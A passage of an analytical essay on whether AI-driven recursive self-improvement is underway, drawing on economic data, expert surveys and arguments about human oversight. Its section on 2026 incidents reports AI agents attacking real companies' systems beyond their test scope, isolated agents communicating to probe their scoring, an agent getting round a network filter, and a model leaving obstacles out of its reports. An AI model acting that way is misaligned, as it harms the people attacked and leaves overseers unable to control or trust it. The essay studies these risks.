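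The revenue figures are also less dramatic as a share of the whole economy. On the reports above, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $135 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world output. If that tripled every year, it would pass 10% in a little over four years, but growth that follows an S-curve could slow before then. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) asks whether AI is a normal technology, and Kapoor and Narayanan report that Thompson agrees with them about the labour market so far. Economic growth was ordinary, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has every reason to talk up demand, has called adoption "surprisingly slow" (quoted in The Irish Times, *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?*, 2026).

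The figures suggest that AI is spreading faster than electricity did, but most firms have yet to reorganise around it. AI revenue can grow fast while productivity stays flat, because firms pay for a new tool before they have learned to use it well, and some will find it wasn't worth the money.

### What economic statistics can't detect

The start of an intelligence explosion would barely show up in these statistics. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 researchers who each produce work worth $1 million a year, and AI makes them ten times as productive. The extra work would be worth $45 billion a year, about 0.14% of American output and less than the economy normally grows in a month. The increase in measured GDP would be even smaller, because statisticians mostly value a company's own research at what it costs. A company's AI could therefore go through several rounds of self-improvement before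 GDP growth looked unusual.

Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore strong evidence that AI hasn't yet transformed the economy, but we can infer very little from it about what might happen inside a laboratory in 2028. The evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be stronger if AI could do nearly all desk work and growth still stayed at 2% for another decade.

AI companies' financial accounts are more informative about the economic feedback loop, because revenue pays for chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a single firm can run this loop by itself with hardly any effect on the wider economy, and they consider it self-evident that this is already happening.

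But the loop can't keep growing for long unless customers' spending on AI grows too. By Epoch AI's estimate, the industry already invests nearly $1 trillion a year, a little under 1% of world output. If that investment tripled every year, it would reach about two-thirds of world output within four years, which is impossible unless output also grows enormously. Either AI spreads through the economy fast enough to pay for the chips, or growth in computing power slows and researchers have to get more of their progress from better algorithms. Slow adoption could therefore hold back progress in the laboratories too, though only after several more years of rapid growth.

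## Whether people would still understand and steer events

The more slowly AI is adopted, the more time people would have to see what it is doing and change course. But we can't tell from the shape of the growth curve whether they would have enough time. An S-curve with a high ceiling could leave people living with machines far more capable than they are, while endless exponential growth at 2% a year would be easy to keep up with.

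If machines' abilities levelled off, people could study them at leisure and might eventually understand most of what had happened. But they wouldn't automatically regain control of the decisions they had handed over while the machines were improving. For example, a government that let machines run its power grid might find ten years later that none of its staff knew how to run it.

So the speed of events matters only relative to the time people need to notice a problem, understand it and respond.

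### A decade of progress every year

Ord gives an example without runaway growth, in which AI makes AI research ten times as fast and the multiplier never rises again. Each year then brings as much progress as people would have made in a decade without AI's help. If growth was exponential before, it is still exponential. Ord thinks this speedup would be enough to introduce many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

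At ten times the pace, the three years of progress between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview would have taken less than four months. The table applies the same multiplier to some activities people do at their own speed.

| Process | How long it takes | AI progress in that time, at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| A safety test before a release | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3 years 3 months | 33 years |
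| An American president's term | 4 years | 40 years |
| A child's schooling | 12 years | 120 years |

If AI also sped up safety tests, courts and newspapers tenfold, people would be no further behind than they are now. Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the processes that create risks more than those that reduce them. That seems likely, because a company can get more AI researchers by renting chips but has no similar way to make voters or directors decide faster.

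The steps between models would also get bigger. If a company released a model every three months, each would be two and a half years ahead of the last. Ord points out that society would then lose the chance to learn from the faults of moderately capable systems. The company could keep the steps small by releasing models ten times as often, but everyone would have only nine days to find the faults in each. A rival three months behind would be missing two and a half years of progress, which would make it more likely that one company ends up with everything.

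Whether people can keep up depends on a field's starting pace as well as the multiplier. If bridge design improves by 1% a year, ten times the pace is about 10% a year, and engineers could cope with that. AI is a harder case because it was already moving fast before any speedup.

### Vinge's wall

Vinge thought people could not foresee a world shaped by greater minds, even if they had plenty of time to think about it. He wrote that science-fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and he had experienced this himself. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on LessWrong, quotes his account of trying to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

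Felten objects that enormous technical change can leave life much as it was. In his second post for Princeton CITP, from January 2018, he points out that computing power had improved roughly ten-billion-fold without fundamentally changing human existence. People have to turn computing power into things they value, such as health, and each doubling seems to add less. American life expectancy supports his argument, since it rose by only about 0.2% a year, from about 71 years in 1970 to about 79 in 2018.

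But during those decades, people did the work of turning computing power into medicine. If machines could do that work too, progress would no longer depend on people finding uses for them. Drug trials would still take years, so health might still improve gradually. Felten's comparison is a poorer guide to work that machines could do without such trials.

Naam objects that people already live among superhuman minds, namely corporations. He thinks digital minds would be a very big deal, but not an event horizon that nobody can see past. In a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky, he added that people already build filters and firewalls against technology that runs out of control, such as spam, malware and high-frequency trading, and said he was getting less spam than ten years earlier. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Dvorsky and Naam agree that the word "singularity" has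 become too vague to be much use. Dvorsky still defends a narrow meaning, a "social event horizon" or blind spot in our predictions, and doubts that firewalls would stop a system clever enough to break into them or turn them to its own purposes.

Corporations are good evidence that people can regulate something more capable than any one person. But regulators depend on corporations being made up of people, who can resign, talk to journalists and go to prison. A firm staffed by copies of one program might have no whistleblowers.

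### Predicting the result without the moves

The best reply to Vinge accepts part of his argument. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have known its moves in advance. But they knew it would try to win, and they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. This is called *Vingean uncertainty*, in which we become less confident about a system's exact actions and more confident about the outcome as the system gets more capable.

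The article illustrates this with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before every move, a spectator writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random, using those odds. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes a move that surprises her, it is probably a blunder, whereas a surprising move by Deep Blue is probably better than anything she had thought of.

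This refutes the idea that we can know nothing about minds greater than ours. The example works because the spectator knows what Deep Blue was programmed to do, and because chess has a small, closed set of legal moves. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but does know that it won't reach out and knock the board over. Nobody has a comparable list of what an AI agent with an internet connection can do. Developers also know the aims of today's systems only roughly, because they train the systems instead of programming aims into them.

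Predicting a result is also different from being able to change it. Someone playing Deep Blue can correctly predict that she will lose, but she can't prevent it. A client can't predict his barrister's arguments, but he chooses the aim and can dismiss her. People could therefore steer AI without understanding each step, as long as they could set its aims, judge its results and replace it.

The same problem comes up whenever one system builds the next. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, whoever approves a successor's design has to do so without knowing exactly what the successor will do. This applies both to a person approving an AI system and to an AI system approving its own replacement. In the second case, people would be relying on one machine's judgement of another, which neither they nor the first machine could predict in detail.

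### What could stay the same

Some parts of life depend very little on new discoveries. A pregnancy takes nine months, children need years of care, and people want the company of other people. People also value some activities because humans do them. Nearly thirty years after Deep Blue's victory, people still play chess and follow human champions, even though a program on a phone would beat any of them.

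Chess also shows how authority can shift to machines while institutions stay the same. Chess still has its clubs, tournaments and titles, but when a grandmaster and a good program disagree about a move, almost everyone believes the program. This does no harm in chess. If a finance ministry deferred to its AI system in the same way, the minister would still sign the budget and parliament would still vote on it, but neither would decide much of what was in it.

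Familiar institutions and family life aren't enough to make change recognisably human, because private life could stay familiar long after people had lost their influence over events.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that control depends more on institutions than on intelligence. They distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of ten thousand years ago, but are far more powerful because they have better tools and organisations. How powerful an AI system is therefore depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. Narayanan and Kapoor want to control AI with methods engineers already use for other hazardous systems, such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs. They expect more and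 more human jobs to consist of supervising AI.

This view is attractive partly because it doesn't require AI to remain stupid. Its main weakness is that competition could lead people to grant the permissions and drop the supervision. Suppose an AI system makes 5,000 decisions a day for a company and gets one in a thousand badly wrong. A supervisor who checks 50 a day at random will find a bad one about every 20 days, by which time about 100 bad decisions will have gone through. To check every decision, the company would need 100 supervisors. A rival that employs none will be cheaper and faster, at least until something goes wrong.

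Naam describes the military version of this problem. People now pilot drones by radio, but an enemy can jam the signal, and human reflexes are slow. At some point, he says, the country that deploys autonomous drones will have an advantage. Generals who expect the other side's machines to shoot first would then have a reason to deploy their own, even if they don't believe that machines make better decisions.

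Narayanan and Kapoor answer that badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business, and that regulators can help. This is convincing where a company's mistakes quickly hurt its own business, as when a self-driving car crashes. It is less convincing where the harm falls on other people or appears years later. AI companies themselves face competitive pressure. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that it had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

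### Altman's gentle singularity

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started", a claim that people hotly debated on social media (Fortune, 2025). He thinks living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable", because wonders quickly become routine. He adds that exponential progress always looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back. He expects intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s and whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he expects people to still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

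He is right about exponentials, but he also says that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. That would be 10 or 120 times the old pace, so the growth rate itself would change. He offers people's experience of the five years before 2025 as reassurance, but it is evidence of how they cope with a steady rate, and much weaker evidence of what happens when the rate jumps.

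Altman also cites the Industrial Revolution, after which people found new work. But British wages lagged well behind output for about the first half-century, and most of the workers did not live to see the end of that period. If a similar change took five years, far more of it would happen within the career of someone trained for the old economy.

The more serious objection is that people can get used to something without having a say in it. Altman himself calls social media feeds an example of misaligned AI, because they keep people scrolling by exploiting short-term preferences at the expense of long-term ones. Billions of people have adapted to these feeds and use them every day, but they still haven't fixed the fault. Nearly everything Altman expects to survive, such as loving one's family and swimming in lakes, was also possible under absolute monarchs, whose subjects had little say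 in how they were ruled.

Altman's argument for a good outcome depends largely on two conditions. He first wants developers to solve the alignment problem, which means reliably getting AI systems to pursue what people collectively want over the long term. He then wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any company or country. In the essay, he says little about how to meet these conditions while companies are racing each other.

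### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) discusses in more detail what would set the pace of change. He imagines an AI system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks it is wrong to expect this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" either to transform the world within days or to add very little.

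His reason is that progress depends on more than intelligence. He lists the slow experiments and missing data that Kelly described, and adds chaotic systems that nobody can predict, the limits of physics, and laws and habits. He says regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, even though both technologies worked. He expects AI to find ways round many of these obstacles over time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on animals.

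The blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes Amodei's prediction that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. That is Ord's tenfold speed-up applied to one field. Amodei bases his prediction on the observation that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. A small number of people make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that talent is scarcer than laboratory time. The gene-editing method CRISPR comes from a bacterial defence system that biologists had known about since the 1980s, but about 25 years passed before anyone realised that it could edit genes in general.

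If he is right about medicine, people could probably still follow what was happening. Doctors would have to learn in one year what used to take ten, but each treatment would still go through trials that people design, interpret and can stop.

However, the brakes Amodei lists don't slow all activities equally. An AI system that trades shares, breaks into computers or writes its successor's code doesn't have to wait for cells to grow, and people most need to control activities like these. Laws and habits, unlike the speed of light, constrain an AI only if it respects them. Amodei says that an aligned AI wouldn't want to break the law or harm people, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". He says at the start that the essay describes what could happen if everything goes right, so it assumes human control. Two years later he called for the whole industry to slow down.

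### The incidents of 2026

Several AI agents went beyond their permitted scope in 2026, which gives some evidence of how quickly people notice and respond. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Comments by Altman and Elon Musk at about that time renewed attention to the word "singularity", according to Fortune (2026).

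METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Someone reading one item a minute for eight hours a day would have needed 146 days to read them all. But METR's investigators could still make sense of what had happened afterwards, and concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scoring them.

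The case shows that a large group of agents can do serious things that nobody asked for, and that the company running them can take a week to notice. Outsiders had a plausible explanation within about six weeks, so the case doesn't show that such behaviour is beyond human understanding. Nobody has published how many similar tests passed without incident, so we don't know how often agents do this.

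Anthropic's incidents took longer to become public. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic may have known for some time before the disclosure, so the gap of three months or more is an upper limit on how long it took to notice. The tests were misconfigured, so the incidents are evidence of human carelessness as much as of disobedient models. This is still a concern, because careless people will also set up the tests of more capable systems.

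If AI progress had been ten times as fast, the week that OpenAI needed would have seen ten weeks' worth of progress, and a three-month delay would have seen two and a half years' worth. At that speed, people could respond as quickly as they did in 2026 and still be far too late.

### The pauses

The companies responded by pausing some of their work. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got round a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. According to the Press Trust of India, the company then paused other training and testing of its most capable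 models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

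In 2026 people could still switch the machines off, and companies with a lot of money at stake were willing to do it. This counts against Vinge's belief that competition makes restraint useless, and against any claim that events were already out of control. But these systems didn't seriously resist being stopped, and the companies could withstand a few weeks' delay. This evidence doesn't show whether a company would pause for a year with a rival just behind it.

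Shelving a release is also a weaker measure than it sounds, because it keeps the model from customers but researchers may go on using it inside the company, where self-improvement happens. The September pause was more relevant to an intelligence explosion because it covered tool use by the most capable models, and an agent can't do much research without tools.

All these pauses were voluntary, and most followed an incident. Ord mentions alternatives, including limits on how much capability may rise in a month and compulsory pauses when it reaches set levels. Such rules wouldn't depend on somebody noticing an attack first, though they would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily game.

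OpenAI was releasing new models again by November, so its customers waited only about a month longer than planned. GPT-6.2 Astra's greater tendency to omit known obstacles from its reports also matters, because supervisors who can't read 70,000 messages have to rely on such reports.

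## What experts expect, and how earlier forecasts fared

No company has yet handed its AI research over to machines completely, so predictions of what would happen next rely partly on expert opinion. Experts have forecast three different things: when AI will match people at everything, when it will do AI research without them, and whether progress will then become explosive. An expert might give an 80% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 25% chance that explosive progress would follow soon afterwards. The chance of both is then 20%, so quoting the 80% as the chance of an intelligence explosion would overstate the expert's estimate fourfold.

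### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who published at leading machine-learning conferences. It asks when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, leaving aside tasks where being human is itself an advantage. Each participant also gets one of three questions about an intelligence explosion.

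In one of these, participants say how likely they think it is that the following argument is "broadly correct": if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and in less than five years this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times as fast.

The other two questions assume that human-level AI will exist. One asks for the chance that global technological improvement will then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, and the other asks for the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". Participants answer both for two years and thirty years after human-level AI. The table draws on AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The 2022 survey also gives most of the 2016 answers. The last four rows are median answers.

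| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even chance of human-level AI by | 2061 | 2059 | 2047 |
| Find the argument likely (over 60%) | 29% | 33% | 29% |
| Find it unlikely (40% or less) | 49% | 46% | 47% |
| Dramatic speed-up within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatic speed-up within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Vastly better machines within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
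| Vastly better machines within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The expected date of human-level AI came forward by 14 years, but the answers about what would follow hardly changed. Evidently, ChatGPT and its competitors impressed researchers without convincing them that an explosion had become more likely. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes an older survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013, that used a less demanding definition of human-level AI. The median chance given for superintelligence within two years of reaching that level was also 10%.

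*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, covers the newest edition of the survey, for which AI Impacts questioned researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The forecast date moved again, to 2042, and the response rate fell to 10%. Portfolio gives no figures for the questions about an intelligence explosion.

Going by these answers, the typical researcher expects a large speed-up over decades and thinks a sudden one possible but unlikely. But the low two-year figures are weaker evidence against an explosion than they look, because machines may automate AI research long before they can replace every plumber and surgeon. A participant who expected an explosion in between would expect technology to be advancing very fast already when human-level AI arrived, and so might well give a low chance of a further tenfold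 rise.

A more basic reason for caution is that the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked some participants when all occupations, instead of all tasks, would be fully automatable. An occupation consists of tasks, so this should happen no later. Yet the even-odds date was 2116 in the 2023 survey and 2098 in the newest one, 56 years after that survey's date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the gap as an example of this wording effect. Such a large gap suggests that respondents had no settled view of when full automation would be possible.

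The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a monthly panel of AI experts, economists and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting political and economic events). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

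A correction to *Introducing LEAP* explains that the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that events had most closely matched the "rapid" scenario for AI progress. People have misquoted this figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. An expert could predict 23% because she saw a 23% chance that everyone would agree progress had been rapid, or because she was sure it would be slow and expected 23% of her colleagues to misjudge it.

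### Forecasts of automated AI research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked researchers directly about the research loop. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

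Seventeen of them described roughly the same path, on which AI gets very good at programming, then takes over parts of research projects, then runs whole projects. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Company researchers mostly thought that steady improvement would be enough to automate AI research, while academics more often expected to need new ideas. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. A PhD student doubted that current models could come up with ideas that change the field, partly because nobody can tell beforehand which ideas will.

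Only two of the 25 researchers clearly rejected the premise that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that this would lead to explosive growth. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews.

In the definition at the start of Field and colleagues' paper, the loop produces "exponential growth in AI capabilities", while the definition attached to the interview questions refers to explosive growth beyond our comprehension. By some measures, AI already grows exponentially, so two interviewees who both "expect an intelligence explosion" may expect very different things.

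In May 2026, Clark gave one of the boldest dated forecasts. He put the chance at 60% or more that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. He didn't expect this in 2026, but thought a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least among models well short of the leading ones. The Decoder reported that he gave about 30% for 2027.

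Clark's forecast covers automation, but not how much faster progress would become. It could come true without an intelligence explosion. For example, an AI system might build its successor alone but take as long as today's staff do.

In METR's pilot study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective computing would accelerate threefold by 2029, packing three years' growth into one. Effective computing counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. AI Impacts also got a median of 20% for a dramatic speed-up, but its question assumed that human-level AI already existed. METR's experts had to allow for the possibility that AI wouldn't automate much research by 2029, so their 20% implies a considerably higher chance of acceleration if it did. However, a threefold acceleration is much less than the tenfold one AI Impacts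 asked about.

### The joint paper of September 2026

In September 2026, 22 people from rival companies, universities and research institutes set out the case together. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Clark. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. They make these claims about it:

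- AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it.
- Some "tentative extrapolations" suggest that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028.
- Preliminary evidence, some of it mixed or indirect, suggests that automation could set off an explosion through better software alone.
- The productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but those from newer systems are probably approaching it.

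They give no probability of an explosion. Their strongest claim about the evidence is that it is consistent with a "coherent pathway" to one. That is a modest claim, because the evidence is also consistent with progress continuing at its present pace.

The mid-2028 date comes from extending the trend in METR's time horizons. Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach about 1,700 hours by mid-2028, or ten months of full-time work. At the pre-2024 pace of one doubling every seven months, it would reach only about six weeks of full-time work. The date could therefore still hold if progress slowed somewhat, but not if it returned to the pre-2024 pace. The date also depends on research projects resembling METR's test tasks.

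Chan and colleagues also estimate how many AI researchers a company could run. OpenAI's chips can produce about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and an AI system uses around half a million on a task that takes a person a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that systems as good as the best human researchers would cost no more to run than today's, and that OpenAI would stop serving customers.

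Their most striking calculation uses Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research. Averaged over three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so after full automation each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as now.

But they acknowledge that this calculation leaves out any shortage of computing power or data. If the supply of chips were fixed and computing power had the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill give it, each doubling would instead take about 45% longer than the last. In two of the three fields, the range for the return also includes values below 1, so progress might slow even without a shortage.

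Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, and say there is no direct evidence on whether long training runs would slow progress. They want governments to require companies to report the spending figures that Cunningham and colleagues asked for. The paper is most useful for showing that informed people with different employers can agree that an explosion is a serious possibility and that nobody has the data to say how likely it is. It adds little independent evidence because it relies on the same studies, company figures and METR measurements that others have used.

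### Forecasts that came too early

Two forecasts from 1965 were wrong by decades. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, and the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Vinge's case is less clear. His thirty years from 1993 ended in 2023, the year GPT-4 was released. GPT-4 was not a superhuman intelligence, though it is debatable whether people already had "the means" to create one. Vinge also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, so there are still a few years left for it to arrive within that range. His forecast was much better than Good's or Simon's, considering that computers could barely recognise speech in 1993.

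These forecasts were about when the machines would arrive. Nobody has been able to test Good's further claim that an explosion would follow, because no ultraintelligent machine exists. His mistake about timing is a good reason to distrust confident dates, including current ones, but it is hardly evidence about what such a machine would do.

### Forecasts that came too late

In recent years, forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave an average chance of 2.3% that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold standard in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is still substantially underestimating progress. Modis's tenfold limit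 and the early S-curves for AI were also too low.

A forecast by one of the company researchers in the interviews also looks too cautious. He assumed that METR's time horizon would double every four months, and guessed that it would take another five doublings, until about spring 2027, to reach 40 hours. About six months after the interviews, Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours, which is at most 1.3 doublings short of 40.

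Not every group has underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked a survey of people it loosely describes as junior AI professionals, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly right. However, they were forecasting only about a year ahead, and extending the current trend can work well over that period. It is little help in predicting an intelligence explosion, which would break the trend.

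The best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In it, AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence during 2027, mainly by automating AI research. The project later graded its predictions for 2025. Progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the others were on schedule. If the whole scenario unfolded at 65% of the predicted pace, it would end around the middle of 2029 instead of late 2027.

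The authors assessed their own work, but the unflattering result is more believable for that reason. The assessment covers only the early part of the scenario, before automated research has much effect, so even perfect accuracy there would not show that the prediction of an explosion is right. The AI Futures Project has since become more confident again, judging by the title of its November 2026 update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

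Panels of experts have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests. Raising their estimates of an explosion in proportion would be a mistake, because benchmark scores rose faster than they expected during two years in which the overall pace of progress hardly changed. The people who expected an explosion soonest have so far expected too much.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

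Most people who receive these surveys don't reply. In 2023, 29% of those who answered the question found the explosion argument likely. If only 10% of those who didn't reply would have said the same, the share among all the researchers invited would be about 13%. AI Impacts checked for some kinds of bias. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to take part, but seniority made little difference to opinions on whether advanced AI would be extremely bad. That is reassuring about seniority, but it doesn't show whether people who find the subject silly were less likely to reply.

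The surveys also probably miss many of the people with the most direct knowledge. AI Impacts finds participants through published papers, and the leading companies publish less than they used to. AI Impacts therefore thinks its newest edition under-represents company researchers, according to Portfolio.

Field and colleagues reached company researchers, but their way of choosing participants favoured people interested in the subject. They found seven by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. They looked for people who disagreed, and they don't claim that their sample represents the field. A single author devised the categories for the answers, and Claude helped sort some of them.

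The interviews are more informative about why the two groups differ. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers said their leaders encourage such discussions. They had also seen up close how several confident objections to AI progress failed. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and sceptics in the interviews pointed out that companies have to impress investors.

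Both explanations are probably right. A researcher who uses an unreleased model every day knows something that a professor doesn't, but she may also own shares that would be worth far more if investors expected an intelligence explosion. Portfolio reports that the median LEAP expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading companies do. We would see this gap if the heads knew more, if they were exaggerating, or if the most optimistic people had become the heads.

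Public statements by those heads deserve the least weight. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, August 2026) reported that leading figures in AI believed the singularity had arrived. Axios defined it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. They may well be right by that definition, since AI already helps to build AI, but Vinge meant something far bigger. The joint paper is more credible than such statements, partly because Pachocki and Clark endorsed proposals for closer government supervision of their own employers.

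Nobody in these groups has seen an intelligence explosion or a failed attempt at one, so they haven't been able to learn from their errors as weather forecasters do every day. Their estimates are useful, mainly as a warning against treating the chance as negligible or close to certain. Where they conflict with measurements of what AI adds to research, the measurements should count for more. Several of the forecasts can also be checked soon: the AI Futures Project's by the end of 2027, Clark's by the end of 2028, and the threefold acceleration in METR's pilot by 2029.
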